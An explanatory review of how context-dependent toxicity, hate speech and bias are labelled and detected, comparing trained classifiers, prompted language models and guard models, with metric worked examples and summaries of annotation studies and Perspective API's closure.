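# Detecting toxicity and bias that depend on context: capable language models compared with classifiers

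## Toxicity, bias and context, and how detectors are compared

Toxicity detection is the use of software to find abusive or prejudiced language in what people post online and in what AI systems write. It is difficult because abuse doesn't always contain abusive words. "You should go home" is kind advice to a colleague with a fever, but an attack when it answers a stranger who has just written about immigrating. A program given only those four words cannot tell the two apart, however well it processes English.

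For about a decade, the standard tools were small models trained on comments that people had labeled toxic or harmless. General-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do the same job from a written instruction, and they draw on far more information about the world. Does this broader ability make them better at detecting harm that isn't explicit in the wording, or does training for the task still matter more? Both may also miss some harm because the text lacks the information anyone would need to judge it.

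### Toxicity, hate speech and bias

Most of this research defines *toxicity* as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The definition comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used it for experiments at the AI company DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They warned that judgements under this definition depend on the raters, their culture and the context they infer.

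The definition almost guarantees this because it describes an effect on a reader, who might leave the discussion, and readers differ. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is typical. They cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. They argue that the definition "mistakes a reader-dependent phenomenon for a property of the text".

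*Hate speech* overlaps with toxicity, but it targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, so "you're an idiot" is toxic without being hate speech. A courteous essay arguing that members of some religion should never hold public office is hate speech on most definitions, but it may not be toxic, since it may drive nobody away from the forum where it appears. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a catalogue of 21 risks, noted that neither toxicity nor hate speech has a single agreed definition.

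*Bias* is a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays social groups. Weidinger and colleagues separate allocational harm, where a group loses resources or opportunities (for example, when a program ranks women's CVs lower), from representational harm, where a system stereotypes or demeans a group. Detectors can also be biased, for example by flagging harmless posts in African-American English more often than other harmless posts.

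*Context-dependent harm* is toxicity or bias that nobody can recognise from the surface wording of one text.

### Where the deciding information lies

In cases of context-dependent harm, the wording alone does not show whether a text is harmful. These cases otherwise have little in common, and the information that decides them can be in any of five places.

Toxicity may lie in *an inference from the text*. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) distinguish two degrees of implicit toxicity in *ToxiREX*, a collection of Reddit threads in six languages. A comment can assert something harmful in plain words that are not themselves toxic, or it can state one thing while implying another. Their example "white people invented civilization" is praise on its face, and the reader must infer the contempt for everyone else. *Implicit hate speech* is the general term for hostility towards a group that a writer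 conveys by implication, stereotype, irony or coded words, without slurs or threats. *Soft hate*, which is closely related, is a reasonable-sounding argument that breaks no explicit rule but reaches a hostile conclusion about a group.

The context needed to detect toxicity may be *knowledge of the world*. Neo-Nazis write "88" for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but amateur radio operators sign off with "88" to mean "love and kisses". A detector without knowledge of the neo-Nazi code would treat "88" as just a number. Toxicity can also depend on whether a claim is true. Under the annotation scheme that Schouten and colleagues use, a flattering claim about a group, such as "Japanese people have higher IQ", counts as toxic only if an expert would disbelieve it.

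The relevant context may also lie in *earlier turns of the conversation*. Welbl and colleagues had people rate text that a language model had written to continue a human-written opening. In an example from their instructions, the words "in nice houses" are innocuous on their own but toxic as the end of "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses", because they extend a toxic message. Ending the same sentence with "in squalor" would make the remark humane. A text that looks toxic may also be harmless in context, as when someone quotes an insult to reject it. The instructions had no rule for that case, and Welbl and colleagues listed it among the points that confused their raters. They also observed that the same paragraph can mean very different things depending on the preceding text and even on its author's reputation.

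That last remark concerns *the speaker and the community*. A *reclaimed slur* is a slur that members of the targeted group use to express pride or solidarity. "Queer", for example, was a slur for a long time, and LGBT+ people took it up as a name for themselves. Weidinger and colleagues add that outsiders may now use "queer" politely, whereas the reclaimed use of ethnic slurs commonly remains open only to members of the group. A detector would therefore need information about who is speaking, which a post seldom reveals. It would also need to have learned that the distinction exists. According to *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), detectors typically learn from labels that merge all annotators' opinions into one verdict, and this merging loses reclaimed language, among other things.

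Finally, the information may lie in *many outputs taken together*. Suppose a language model writes fantasy stories in which the villain is always a man. No single story is objectionable. Weidinger and colleagues, who give this example, call bias that appears only across many outputs *distributional bias*, as opposed to the "pointwise" kind that a single output shows.

These kinds of context overlap. To judge an "88", one has to know the code and then guess whether a neo-Nazi or a radio amateur wrote it. The distinctions still matter for comparing detectors, because a more capable model can make inferences and draw on world knowledge by itself, but somebody has to supply the parent comment and the speaker's identity, and usually nobody does. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) notes that most existing systems still judge each comment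 without the one it answers or the rest of the thread. A tool that judges one text at a time is unsuitable for detecting distributional bias.

### Classifiers, prompted language models and guard models

A *classifier*, in the narrow sense that the comparison requires, is a model trained on labelled examples to output a harm label or a score. It is usually a small encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers summarising it. Google's BERT is the best-known encoder, and Welbl and colleagues built a classifier from it in a typical way. BERT had already learned the general patterns of English from a large body of text. They then *fine-tuned* it, which means that they trained the existing model further on labelled examples of the task, in this case online comments. Each comment carried the fraction *q* of annotators who had called it toxic. The model outputs a score *p* between 0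 and 1, and training pushes down the quantity

−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The score is therefore a forecast of how many annotators would object. A comment with 0.7 need not be nastier than one with 0.5; more people are likely to call it toxic, which is a different thing.

A classifier trained on labeled examples is not given the rules behind the labels. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the classifier therefore has to infer the policy from what the flagged examples have in common, and has to be retrained when the policy changes.

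A *prompted language model* is a general-purpose model that is given the rules in words, with no training on the task beyond, at most, a few examples in the prompt. Schouten and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o this way to find threads worth annotating. Their prompt contained the Reddit post's title and text, the full conversation and the comment in question, and asked whether the comment was hate speech, true or false. GPT-4o marked about 10% of the threads. The user can add context to this kind of detector by pasting it into the prompt. The user relies on the model's *capability*, its general competence, which researchers measure by size or by scores on broad benchmarks.

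A *guard model* is a language model fine-tuned for moderation. Later guard models followed the design of Meta's Llama Guard. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the smallest version of Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Every input contains a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the format of the answer. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as the score. In some training examples, the researchers deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply the list it was given instead of a fixed standard of what is bad.

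Llama Guard is a trained detector, but it can also be given a new policy in its prompt, which begins to blur the line between trained and prompted detectors. Inan and colleagues reported success with new policies and no retraining, and the tests in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) ran Llama Guard 4 under a policy for the social network Bluesky by replacing the policy text in the prompt. These results weaken the contrast that OpenAI draws in its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) between models with built-in definitions of "unsafe", among which it includes Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, and its own guard model, which reasons step by step about whatever policy the user writes. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists four predefined harm categories for ShieldGemma.

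Some classifiers are also becoming more like large language models in flexibility and accuracy. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that is a small encoder, like a classifier, but takes a list of tasks from the user, like a prompted model. When judging prompts, it scored within 1.7 F1 points of the best of several guard models 23 to 90 times its size. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a classifier with 395 million parameters, which answers in a single pass, performed about as well as a far larger guard model that writes out its reasoning first. The paper concludes that either the usual tests are too easy to reward reasoning or nobody has established that moderation needs it. Both results concern harmful requests to chatbots and the replies to them, so they apply only loosely to irony or reclaimed slurs.

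Comparisons between language models and classifiers are hard to interpret because the two usually differ in size, in training on the task, in whether they see the rules and in how much of the conversation they receive. Any of these could explain a difference in the results. A cleaner design changes one at a time. *VASTU* (2026) partly does this by comparing a fine-tuned encoder, prompted frontier models and fine-tuned small language models on comments from 15 Reddit communities, with different amounts of context for the prompted models. But its task is to recognise what a community values, which is not the same as detecting abuse.

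### Measuring a detector

In an invented example, people label 1,000 comments and find 100 of them harmful. A detector then checks the same comments.

| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

- *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the detector flags: 60/100 = 0.60.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 60/150 = 0.40.
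- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the detector flags: 90/900 = 0.10.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low: 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48.
- *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters beyond chance, and one of the raters can be a detector. Here the detector and the human labels agree on 870 comments, a rate of 0.87. Two raters who flagged 15% and 10% of the comments at random would agree at a rate of 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the detector achieves: (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.41. Chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

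The list leaves out accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, because a detector that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 0.90, higher than this detector's 0.87. Welbl and colleagues' BERT classifier had an accuracy of 96.8% on comments outside its training set, which is hard to interpret without knowing what share of those comments were toxic.

Recall misleads in the opposite direction, because a detector that flags all 1,000 comments has a recall of 1.00 even though its precision is only 0.10 and its false positive rate is 1.00. If a new model catches more implicit hate than an old one, that alone does not show that it understands more, since it may just flag more comments overall.

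*AUC* (AUROC in some papers) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. Calculating it requires the detector's scores, which the table does not contain. A language model that answers only yes or no does not provide scores either, unless someone reads off the probability of its answer, as with Llama Guard. A detector can rank comments well, and so have a good AUC, but still make bad decisions because its threshold is in the wrong place.

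F1 scores from different datasets are not comparable without more information, because F1 depends on the share of harmful comments in the test set. A detector with a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.71 if half the comments are harmful. If one in a hundred is harmful, the same detector's F1 falls to 0.10, because false alarms from the many harmless comments far outnumber the hits. An F1 from a test set with equal halves is therefore a poor guide to how the detector would perform on a real forum.

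### The rise and closure of Perspective API

For most of this history, Perspective was the standard classifier for comparison. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, after a collaboration with Wikimedia on personal attacks. It was free, took about a tenth of a second per text and eventually covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Researchers adopted it for the same practical reasons, and later because other researchers were already using it. Widely used tests of language models, including RealToxicityPrompts (100,000 sentence openings for a model to continue), relied on Perspective's scores.

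Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, and will not directly help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw explains that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. These reasons concern the market and don't show which detectors are better.

Hartmann and colleagues responded to the closure by counting the papers that had come to depend on Perspective, and found 241. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 29 used it to filter language models' training text, and 61 used it to evaluate language models or their output. The remaining 18 were critiques. Perspective was therefore the measuring instrument in the 140 papers that used it for measurement, filtering or evaluation, and its errors directly affected their findings.

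Many of those errors were about context. Perspective scored each short text by itself, so the same words got the same score in any context. It also scored only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from the published documentation. Hartmann and colleagues collect findings that it labelled replies arguing against hate as hateful, flagged reclaimed slurs too often and systematically missed implicit hate speech. Some researchers used it to measure things it was not built for. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Gervais and colleagues (2025) could not get an F1 above 0.33 against human judgements of incivility at any threshold. Tonneau and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective did very poorly at detecting hate speech in real-world samples, but still outperformed the models that academics had built.

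Perspective also changed without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old material and found that results only a few months old had shifted dramatically, with no announcement to explain it. By Hartmann and colleagues' account, the new scores moved about 10,000 of the RealToxicityPrompts openings from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. When a paper from those years reports that a model beats Perspective, the comparison is with one version of Perspective, often unnamed, and nobody will be able to repeat it from January 2027. To reduce this problem, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

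Researchers could also measure Perspective's biases but not explain them. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Early on, it also scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, a failure that Jigsaw published. Because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, outsiders cannot tell whether such gaps come from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

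Perspective was often used both to filter a model's training text and to grade the model, which made the evaluation circular. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on web text from which they had removed whatever Perspective scored as toxic, at several levels of strictness. Perspective then scored the models' output as less toxic. But when people read the output that still scored high after the strongest interventions, they judged most of it harmless. As real toxicity fell, the classifier's mistakes made up a larger share of the high scores. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, compared with 30.2% for the most strictly filtered model.

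*Bye Bye Perspective API* is a position paper, and its case is stronger on what went wrong than on whether other tools would have done better. Hartmann and colleagues admit that Perspective's failures are so well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much, and that no comparable evidence exists for its closed competitors. They also don't think Perspective's successors have solved the problem. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a definition of harm in the prompt, which is an advance, but whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, and people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

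### Three views

There are three views on what should replace Perspective. The first is that language models will detect more context-dependent harm as they become more capable, because they will understand text better. The second is that training for the task matters more than capability, because a detector has to learn what a particular policy or community counts as harmful. The third is that no detector can judge some harms from a single text, because the judgment depends on information outside that text.

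## How people label harm that depends on context

Researchers score a detector by how often it agrees with labels people gave to a set of texts. If those people saw a reply but not the comment it answered, their labels reflect how the reply looks by itself. A detector that understood the whole conversation would then score lower wherever the conversation changes the reply's meaning. The labels also depend on who the annotators were, which definition they used and what the researchers did when annotators disagreed.

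### The same comments with and without context

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the previous comment changes people's judgement. Two separate groups of crowdworkers judged the same 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the title of the discussion and the comment it replied to. Three people in each group judged each comment, and the researchers averaged each group's answers and rounded the result to toxic or non-toxic.

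The group without context labeled 11 comments toxic, and the group with context labeled 16. Nine comments were labeled toxic only with context and four only without it, so the labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. One comment that looked toxic by itself contained the words "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" The parent comment showed that the writer was asking how people might read an icon with a flame above a gay pride emblem.

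Thirteen changes is a small sample, and the two groups consisted of different people, who would have disagreed about some comments even if they had all seen the same thing. If that were the only cause, changes in the two directions should be about equally common, and a split of 9 to 4 or more towards toxicity would occur about 13% of the time. But a second, larger labelling also found more toxicity with context. Crowdworkers called 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic when they saw them without context, and 1.5% of another 10,000 when they saw them with it.

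Pavlopoulos and colleagues used these 20,000 comments to test whether context helps classifiers. Some classifiers were given only the comment, and others were also given its parent. All were scored against labels from people who had seen the parent. Versions of BERT trained on this data had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.76, and including the parent did not improve their performance. Putting the parent before the comment raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.82 for Perspective and from 0.78 to 0.82 for a BERT trained on 100,000 other comments, but neither gain was statistically significant.

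Their explanation is that comments whose label depends on context are too rare for a classifier to learn from or to affect its score. The test was also weak, because each test set was a fifth of a collection with 151 toxic comments and so contained only about 30 of them. The study found no evidence that context helps classifiers, but it did not show that context doesn't help.

Some of the same researchers then repeated the comparison with more comments in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021). They took 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million online comments. Ten annotators had already rated each post without context, and five new annotators rated it with the parent comment in view. The parent comment can change how a post reads. For example, "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile on its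 own, but not as a reply to "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?"

Each post received two scores, the share of annotators who called it toxic without context and the share who did so with context. Its *context sensitivity* is the difference:

δ = *s*(without context) − *s*(with context).

A positive δ means context made the post seem less toxic. The score stayed the same for 66.1% of posts, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. When the researchers converted the scores to yes-or-no labels, 5.3% of the labels changed, almost the same share as on Wikipedia. Xenos and colleagues call the fall in toxicity consistent with the 2020 study, but that study's figures show a rise.

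The unequal numbers of annotators could account for much of the fall. Suppose one reader in a hundred would call a certain post toxic, with or without context. A group of ten annotators has about a 10% chance of including such a reader, and a group of five has about a 5% chance, so the score would appear to fall about twice as often as it rises, compared with the observed ratio of 2.5 to 1.

Xenos and colleagues also introduced the task of predicting δ from the post alone, so that moderators and dataset builders would know when to look up the parent. Their best model, based on BERT, identified context-sensitive posts with an AUC of 0.80. They used it to select 250 posts from the full collection, and new annotations showed that 99 were context-sensitive, compared with 43 of 250 random posts. They also ran Perspective on the 10,000 posts with and without the parent. Including the parent made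 no visible difference over the whole set, but it reduced Perspective's error on posts whose score had moved by at least 0.2. This supports the explanation from 2020 that averaging over ordinary comments hides the benefit of context.

On Twitter, context made a larger difference. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) reports on 8,018 tweets that the same pool of crowdworkers labelled twice. They labelled the tweets first with the preceding tweets visible and then, about three months later, without them. The workers called 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it. Much of the difference came from swearing between friends. One tweet, "I'm fucking hanging up now", looks aggressive on its own but was a reply to someone who had joked about making a sweary phone call. The correlation between profanity and an "abusive" label was 0.77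 when workers saw single tweets and 0.39 when they saw the conversation.

Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, examined why those labels had changed. One of them reread the 1,070 tweets with changed labels (12% of the total by their count) and sorted them by cause, without running a new labelling experiment. Of the changes, 81% were from toxic to non-toxic.

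The author judged that context had been needed in 55% of the cases. In 21% the label given without context was simply a mistake, in 10% the label given with context was the mistake, and in 14% the tweet was unclear either way. If this one reader's judgments are right, context mattered for about 7% of the tweets, close to the 5% found elsewhere. Toxic labels mostly disappeared when the conversation was neutral, typically because the swear words were only for emphasis. When a tweet became toxic, the most common reason was a hostile conversation, often about politics.

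Counting the two kinds of change separately resolves much of the apparent conflict between the Wikipedia and Twitter studies over the direction of the effect.

| Texts | Harmless label became toxic | Toxic label became harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 250 Wikipedia comments | 9 of 239 (4%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| 8,018 tweets | about 203 of 6,546 (3%) | about 867 of 1,472 (59%) |

In both samples, a toxic label was far more likely than a harmless one to change when people saw the context, but the Wikipedia sample had very few toxic labels to begin with. Context will therefore tend to lower the number of toxic labels on a forum full of profanity and raise it on a polite one, so neither study shows whether context makes text look worse in general.

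### What the main test sets contain

Most comparisons of detectors on implicit harm use a handful of public datasets, and annotators labelled most of these without any conversation.

For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected 4.7 million tweets that US hate groups' accounts posted from 2015 to 2017, then removed those with slurs or other explicit terms. Three crowdworkers labelled each tweet in a subset of the rest as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. A majority chose implicit hate for 4,909 tweets and neither for 13,291. Trained research assistants then sorted the implicitly hateful tweets into six types, including irony, stereotypes and white grievance.

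One example of irony in ElSherief and colleagues' dataset is "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". They explain that a particular hate group used it to attack Disney for supposedly hiring non-whites. A trade union could use the same words to complain about outsourcing. Their dataset covers coded language well, but some of its labels depend on who is speaking, which the detector can't see.

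*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) collected 44,671 posts from joke forums, Twitter, white supremacist sites and elsewhere, and filtered replies out of the tweets. Annotators said whether each post could offend anyone, whether its author meant to offend and which group it concerned, and they wrote out the stereotype it implied. For example, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified. These written implications make the dataset useful for checking whether a model understands *why* a post is offensive. But annotators also had to guess from the text alone whether the author belonged to the group, and their agreement on this was poor.

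*ToxiGen* is much larger because a language model wrote it. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 lists of toxic or harmless sentences, each list about one of 13 minority groups, and had it generate more like them. This produced 274,186 sentences, 98% of them free of slurs and swear words. Some came from an adversarial method in which a toxicity classifier influenced GPT-3's choice of each word, with the aim of producing toxic sentences that the classifier would rate as harmless and harmless sentences that it would rate as toxic.

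Each ToxiGen training sentence takes its label from the prompt used to generate it, and that label doesn't always fit the sentence. In a check of 250 sentences, people agreed with the label for 95.2% of the ordinary "harmless" sentences but only 67.7% of the ordinary "toxic" ones. For sentences generated with the adversarial method, they agreed with 40.3% of the "toxic" labels. About half of the dataset is labeled "toxic", so roughly 19% of the ordinary labels would be wrong, nearly all of them on harmless sentences marked as toxic. The check was small, with 62 toxic prompts. Results on the separate test set deserve more trust because people rated its 792 sentences directly.

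*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses 3,728 short test cases to test 29 separate abilities. One group of cases checks whether a detector can tell "I love immigrants" from "I hate immigrants". Only one of the 29 tests is about implicit insults. Röttger and colleagues deliberately left out anything that requires context beyond the text. They also left out humour, because the people they interviewed didn't agree on when a joke is hateful. A perfect score therefore means that a detector has mastered the cases that need no context, although the cases with reclaimed slurs don't identify the speaker.

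*COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) varies the context by describing each statement together with a situation, a speaker and a listener. "Your English is very good" is a compliment from a language teacher to a student, but can be an insult from a white man to a non-white colleague. For the hardest test, the researchers took 1,000 everyday slights from a public collection and had GPT-3.5 invent one offensive and one harmless setting for each, which it did for 982. Three annotators rated each statement in each setting, and the final test uses 344 statement-and-setting pairs on which all three agreed.

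Because the wording stays the same across settings, a detector that reads only the statement can't do well. The test is easier than moderating a real forum in one respect, because each setting is a short description of exactly the relevant facts. A forum moderator has to work out from a long thread who is talking to whom, and may never find out.

ToxiREX, the Reddit collection by Schouten and colleagues, is the closest of these datasets to that situation. Its annotators saw each comment in a chain of replies, usually about five comments long, displayed as it would be on Reddit.

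| Test set | Built by | What annotators saw | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | ElSherief and colleagues | One tweet | All three agreed on 45.6% |
| Social Bias Frames | Sap and colleagues | One post | Alpha 0.51 for offensiveness, 0.17 for the author's group |
| ToxiGen, human-rated part | Hartvigsen and colleagues | One sentence | Kappa 0.46 |
| HateCheck | Röttger and colleagues | One sentence | Kappa 0.93 |
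| COBRA, hardest test | Zhou and colleagues | A statement and an invented setting | Unanimous cases only |
| ToxiREX, test part | Schouten and colleagues | A comment in its thread | Kappa 0.42 for toxicity |

The kappas here are Fleiss's version, which extends Cohen's to three or more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure. HateCheck's agreement is 0.93 because it was designed to contain only clear cases. On text from real people, agreement about implicit harm is moderate at best.

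Some papers report higher agreement scores by using a "free-marginal" kappa, which assumes that people guessing at random would use each label equally often. Xenos and colleagues report a free-marginal kappa of 0.84, based on 92% raw agreement. If 5% of all the judgements were "toxic", the usual formula would give a kappa of about 0.16 for the same raw agreement.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators still disagree when they have training and context. In ToxiREX, experts labelled the English and Dutch comments and students labelled the other four languages, but the experts did not agree with each other more than the students did. Agreement on toxicity, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.32 in Dutch and German to 0.60 in Turkish.

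Schouten and colleagues studied why annotators disagreed about 47 English comments. The annotators reviewed their answers, corrected their own mistakes and said whether they could accept each other's answers. Many of the differing answers were compatible. For example, in a comment that connected President Erdoğan, Islam and the Turkish earthquake, one annotator had recorded harm to Muslim Turks and another had recorded bad behaviour by Erdoğan, and the comment contains both. After corrections, and with compatible answers counted as agreement, agreement on each question was at least 72%. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different but defensible readings.

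All the annotators had already agreed that each of the 47 comments implied something toxic, so the analysis can't explain disagreement about whether a comment is toxic, which is what a detector has to decide. It covers only disagreement about what a comment implies. The result is also limited because the annotators were assessing their own answers.

Differing definitions are another cause of disagreement. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) notes that some definitions of hate speech focus on what the author intends, some on the content and form of the words, and some on the effect on the victim. A clumsy compliment, or a hostile remark that nobody notices, can therefore count as hate speech under one definition and not another. Definitions also differ on whom they protect. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) lists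 one that covers negative claims about any group and gives "all poor people are stupid" as an example. HateCheck's definition covers a fixed list of characteristics, such as race, religion and disability, that does not include poverty. Even if a detector interprets the sentence about poor people correctly, its label will be wrong under one of these two definitions.

Laws and platform rules differ in the same way. Bunovska (2026) relabelled an extended version of HateCheck under six definitions for a bachelor's thesis, *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*. The Bulgarian legal definition leaves out sexual orientation, while the Croatian one has an open-ended list of protected groups, so abuse of gay people can be hate speech under the Croatian definition but not the Bulgarian one. Reddit's policy protects only marginalised groups, which changes the label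 of every attack on men or white people.

Sometimes nobody outside a project knows which definition its annotators used. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) needed the definitions behind four datasets to test models against them. The instructions for one dataset, HateXplain, are unpublished, so the paper had to use a definition from an earlier dataset. This affects the comparison between kinds of detector, because a classifier can learn an unpublished rule from thousands of labels, while a prompted language model is given the researcher's definition and may be marked wrong for following it.

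Annotators' backgrounds also affect how they label text. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models trained on the same texts performed differently depending on the first language, age and education of the people who labelled those texts. In another experiment, amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both groups had been trained. Annotators from different countries also disagreed, partly because they read sarcasm differently.

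A majority vote can hide such differences completely. The annotators for Social Bias Frames were 82% White and 4% Black. If each post's three annotators had been a random sample of that pool, Black annotators would have had the majority needed to decide the label on only about one post in 200, even among posts that insulted Black people.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

Researchers differ on how to treat disagreement among annotators. Some treat it as noise. They assume that there is a right answer which some annotators miss, and that taking a majority vote or removing disputed texts brings the labels closer to it. Others treat disagreement as information about how different people understand a text, and this view is becoming more common among researchers, according to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026).

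The case for removing noise begins with the fact that annotators do make mistakes. Anuchitanukul and colleagues put 31% of the changed labels on tweets down to an error in one round or the other. Mistakes also make detectors look more alike than they are. Suppose that a share *e* of the yes-or-no labels in a test set is wrong at random. A detector with true accuracy *a* matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

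*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

Suppose a fraction *e* = 0.1 of the labels are wrong. A detector that is correct 98% of the time then scores 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 88.4%, and one that is correct 88% of the time scores 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 80.4%. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8, and in general it is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. Even a perfect detector would score only 90%, so the best models are the hardest to distinguish with labels like these.

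Labeling errors that follow a pattern can reverse the ranking of detectors, whereas random errors leave it intact on average. For example, 50 of 1,000 comments might deserve a different label in context. If the annotators saw no context, a detector that judges every comment exactly as it looks by itself scores 100%, and one that judges every comment correctly in context scores 95%. More annotators wouldn't help, because they would all be missing the same information.

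The argument for keeping disagreement between labellers is that much of it doesn't look like carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disputes were only about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, and would vanish if both counted as harmful. In 58.2% of cases where two workers disagreed in this way, more than half of the words that either had highlighted were highlighted by both. These workers had noticed mostly the same words but disagreed about whether they made the post hateful or merely offensive.

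Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of BERT. The first learned from majority labels and the second from *soft labels*, which record how annotators split (for example, two thirds hate speech and one third offensive). The third learned to predict how each of 106 annotators would label a post, then averaged those predictions. The first two were right on about 80% of the posts that annotators agreed on and 58% of the disputed ones. The third was right on 83% of the agreed posts and 55% of the disputed ones. When it was wrong about a hateful-or-offensive case, its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the version trained on majority labels.

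They conclude that no training method can repair such labels afterwards. But they measured success on disputed posts by agreement with the majority label, which they consider unreliable. When two out of three annotators choose one label, an annotator picked at random matches the majority only 67% of the time, so 58% is closer to human performance than it looks. Agreement with the majority also doesn't measure how well a model predicts the split between annotators.

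Soft labels can give detectors credit for reflecting disagreement among annotators if researchers also use them for scoring. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* cites a 2025 proposal by Wright and Augenstein to use them in both training and evaluation. The training formula for Welbl and colleagues' classifier shows how this could work. Suppose two out of three annotators call a comment toxic, and one detector gives it a toxicity score of 0.65 while another gives it 0.99. Both detectors are correct when judged against the majority label. The formula, in which lower results are better, gives the first detector 0.64 and the second 1.54, because the second detector's score was close to 1 even though the annotators disagreed.

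Three annotators give only a rough picture of that division, though. If a comment splits the public evenly, three random people will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, and the dataset will record the comment as clear. HateXplain also can't show whether the same people would give the same answers again, or whether their answers vary with their backgrounds. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that, with three annotators per post and no information about who they were, they can't separate real differences in judgement from misreadings.

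The evidence shows that some disputed labels are plain mistakes and others are defensible differences, so neither approach is right for all of them. Removing every disputed text is likely to remove many of the texts whose harm depends on context, because people who lack the context have to guess it and may guess differently. Muhumuza and colleagues instead kept the disputed texts and scored them separately from the agreed ones. Accuracy on the two groups differed by more than 20 points, which the overall accuracy of 69% did not show.

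## The case that better comprehension brings better detection

The sentence "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea" contains no insult and names no group. Readers can see that it is hateful only if they know that slave traders threw captive Africans into that ocean and realize that the black pearls in the tea stand for those captives. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of hate that a detector can't find without outside knowledge.

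A small classifier could learn to flag this sentence from a labelled copy of it, but that wouldn't help it catch a new joke that alludes to a different crime, and nobody can label such jokes before they are made. A general-purpose language model has been trained on text about both the slave trade and bubble tea, and a more capable one is more likely to connect them. On this view, detectors miss implied hostility because they don't understand what the text implies, so whatever improves a language model's comprehension should also improve its detection, without more labelled examples.

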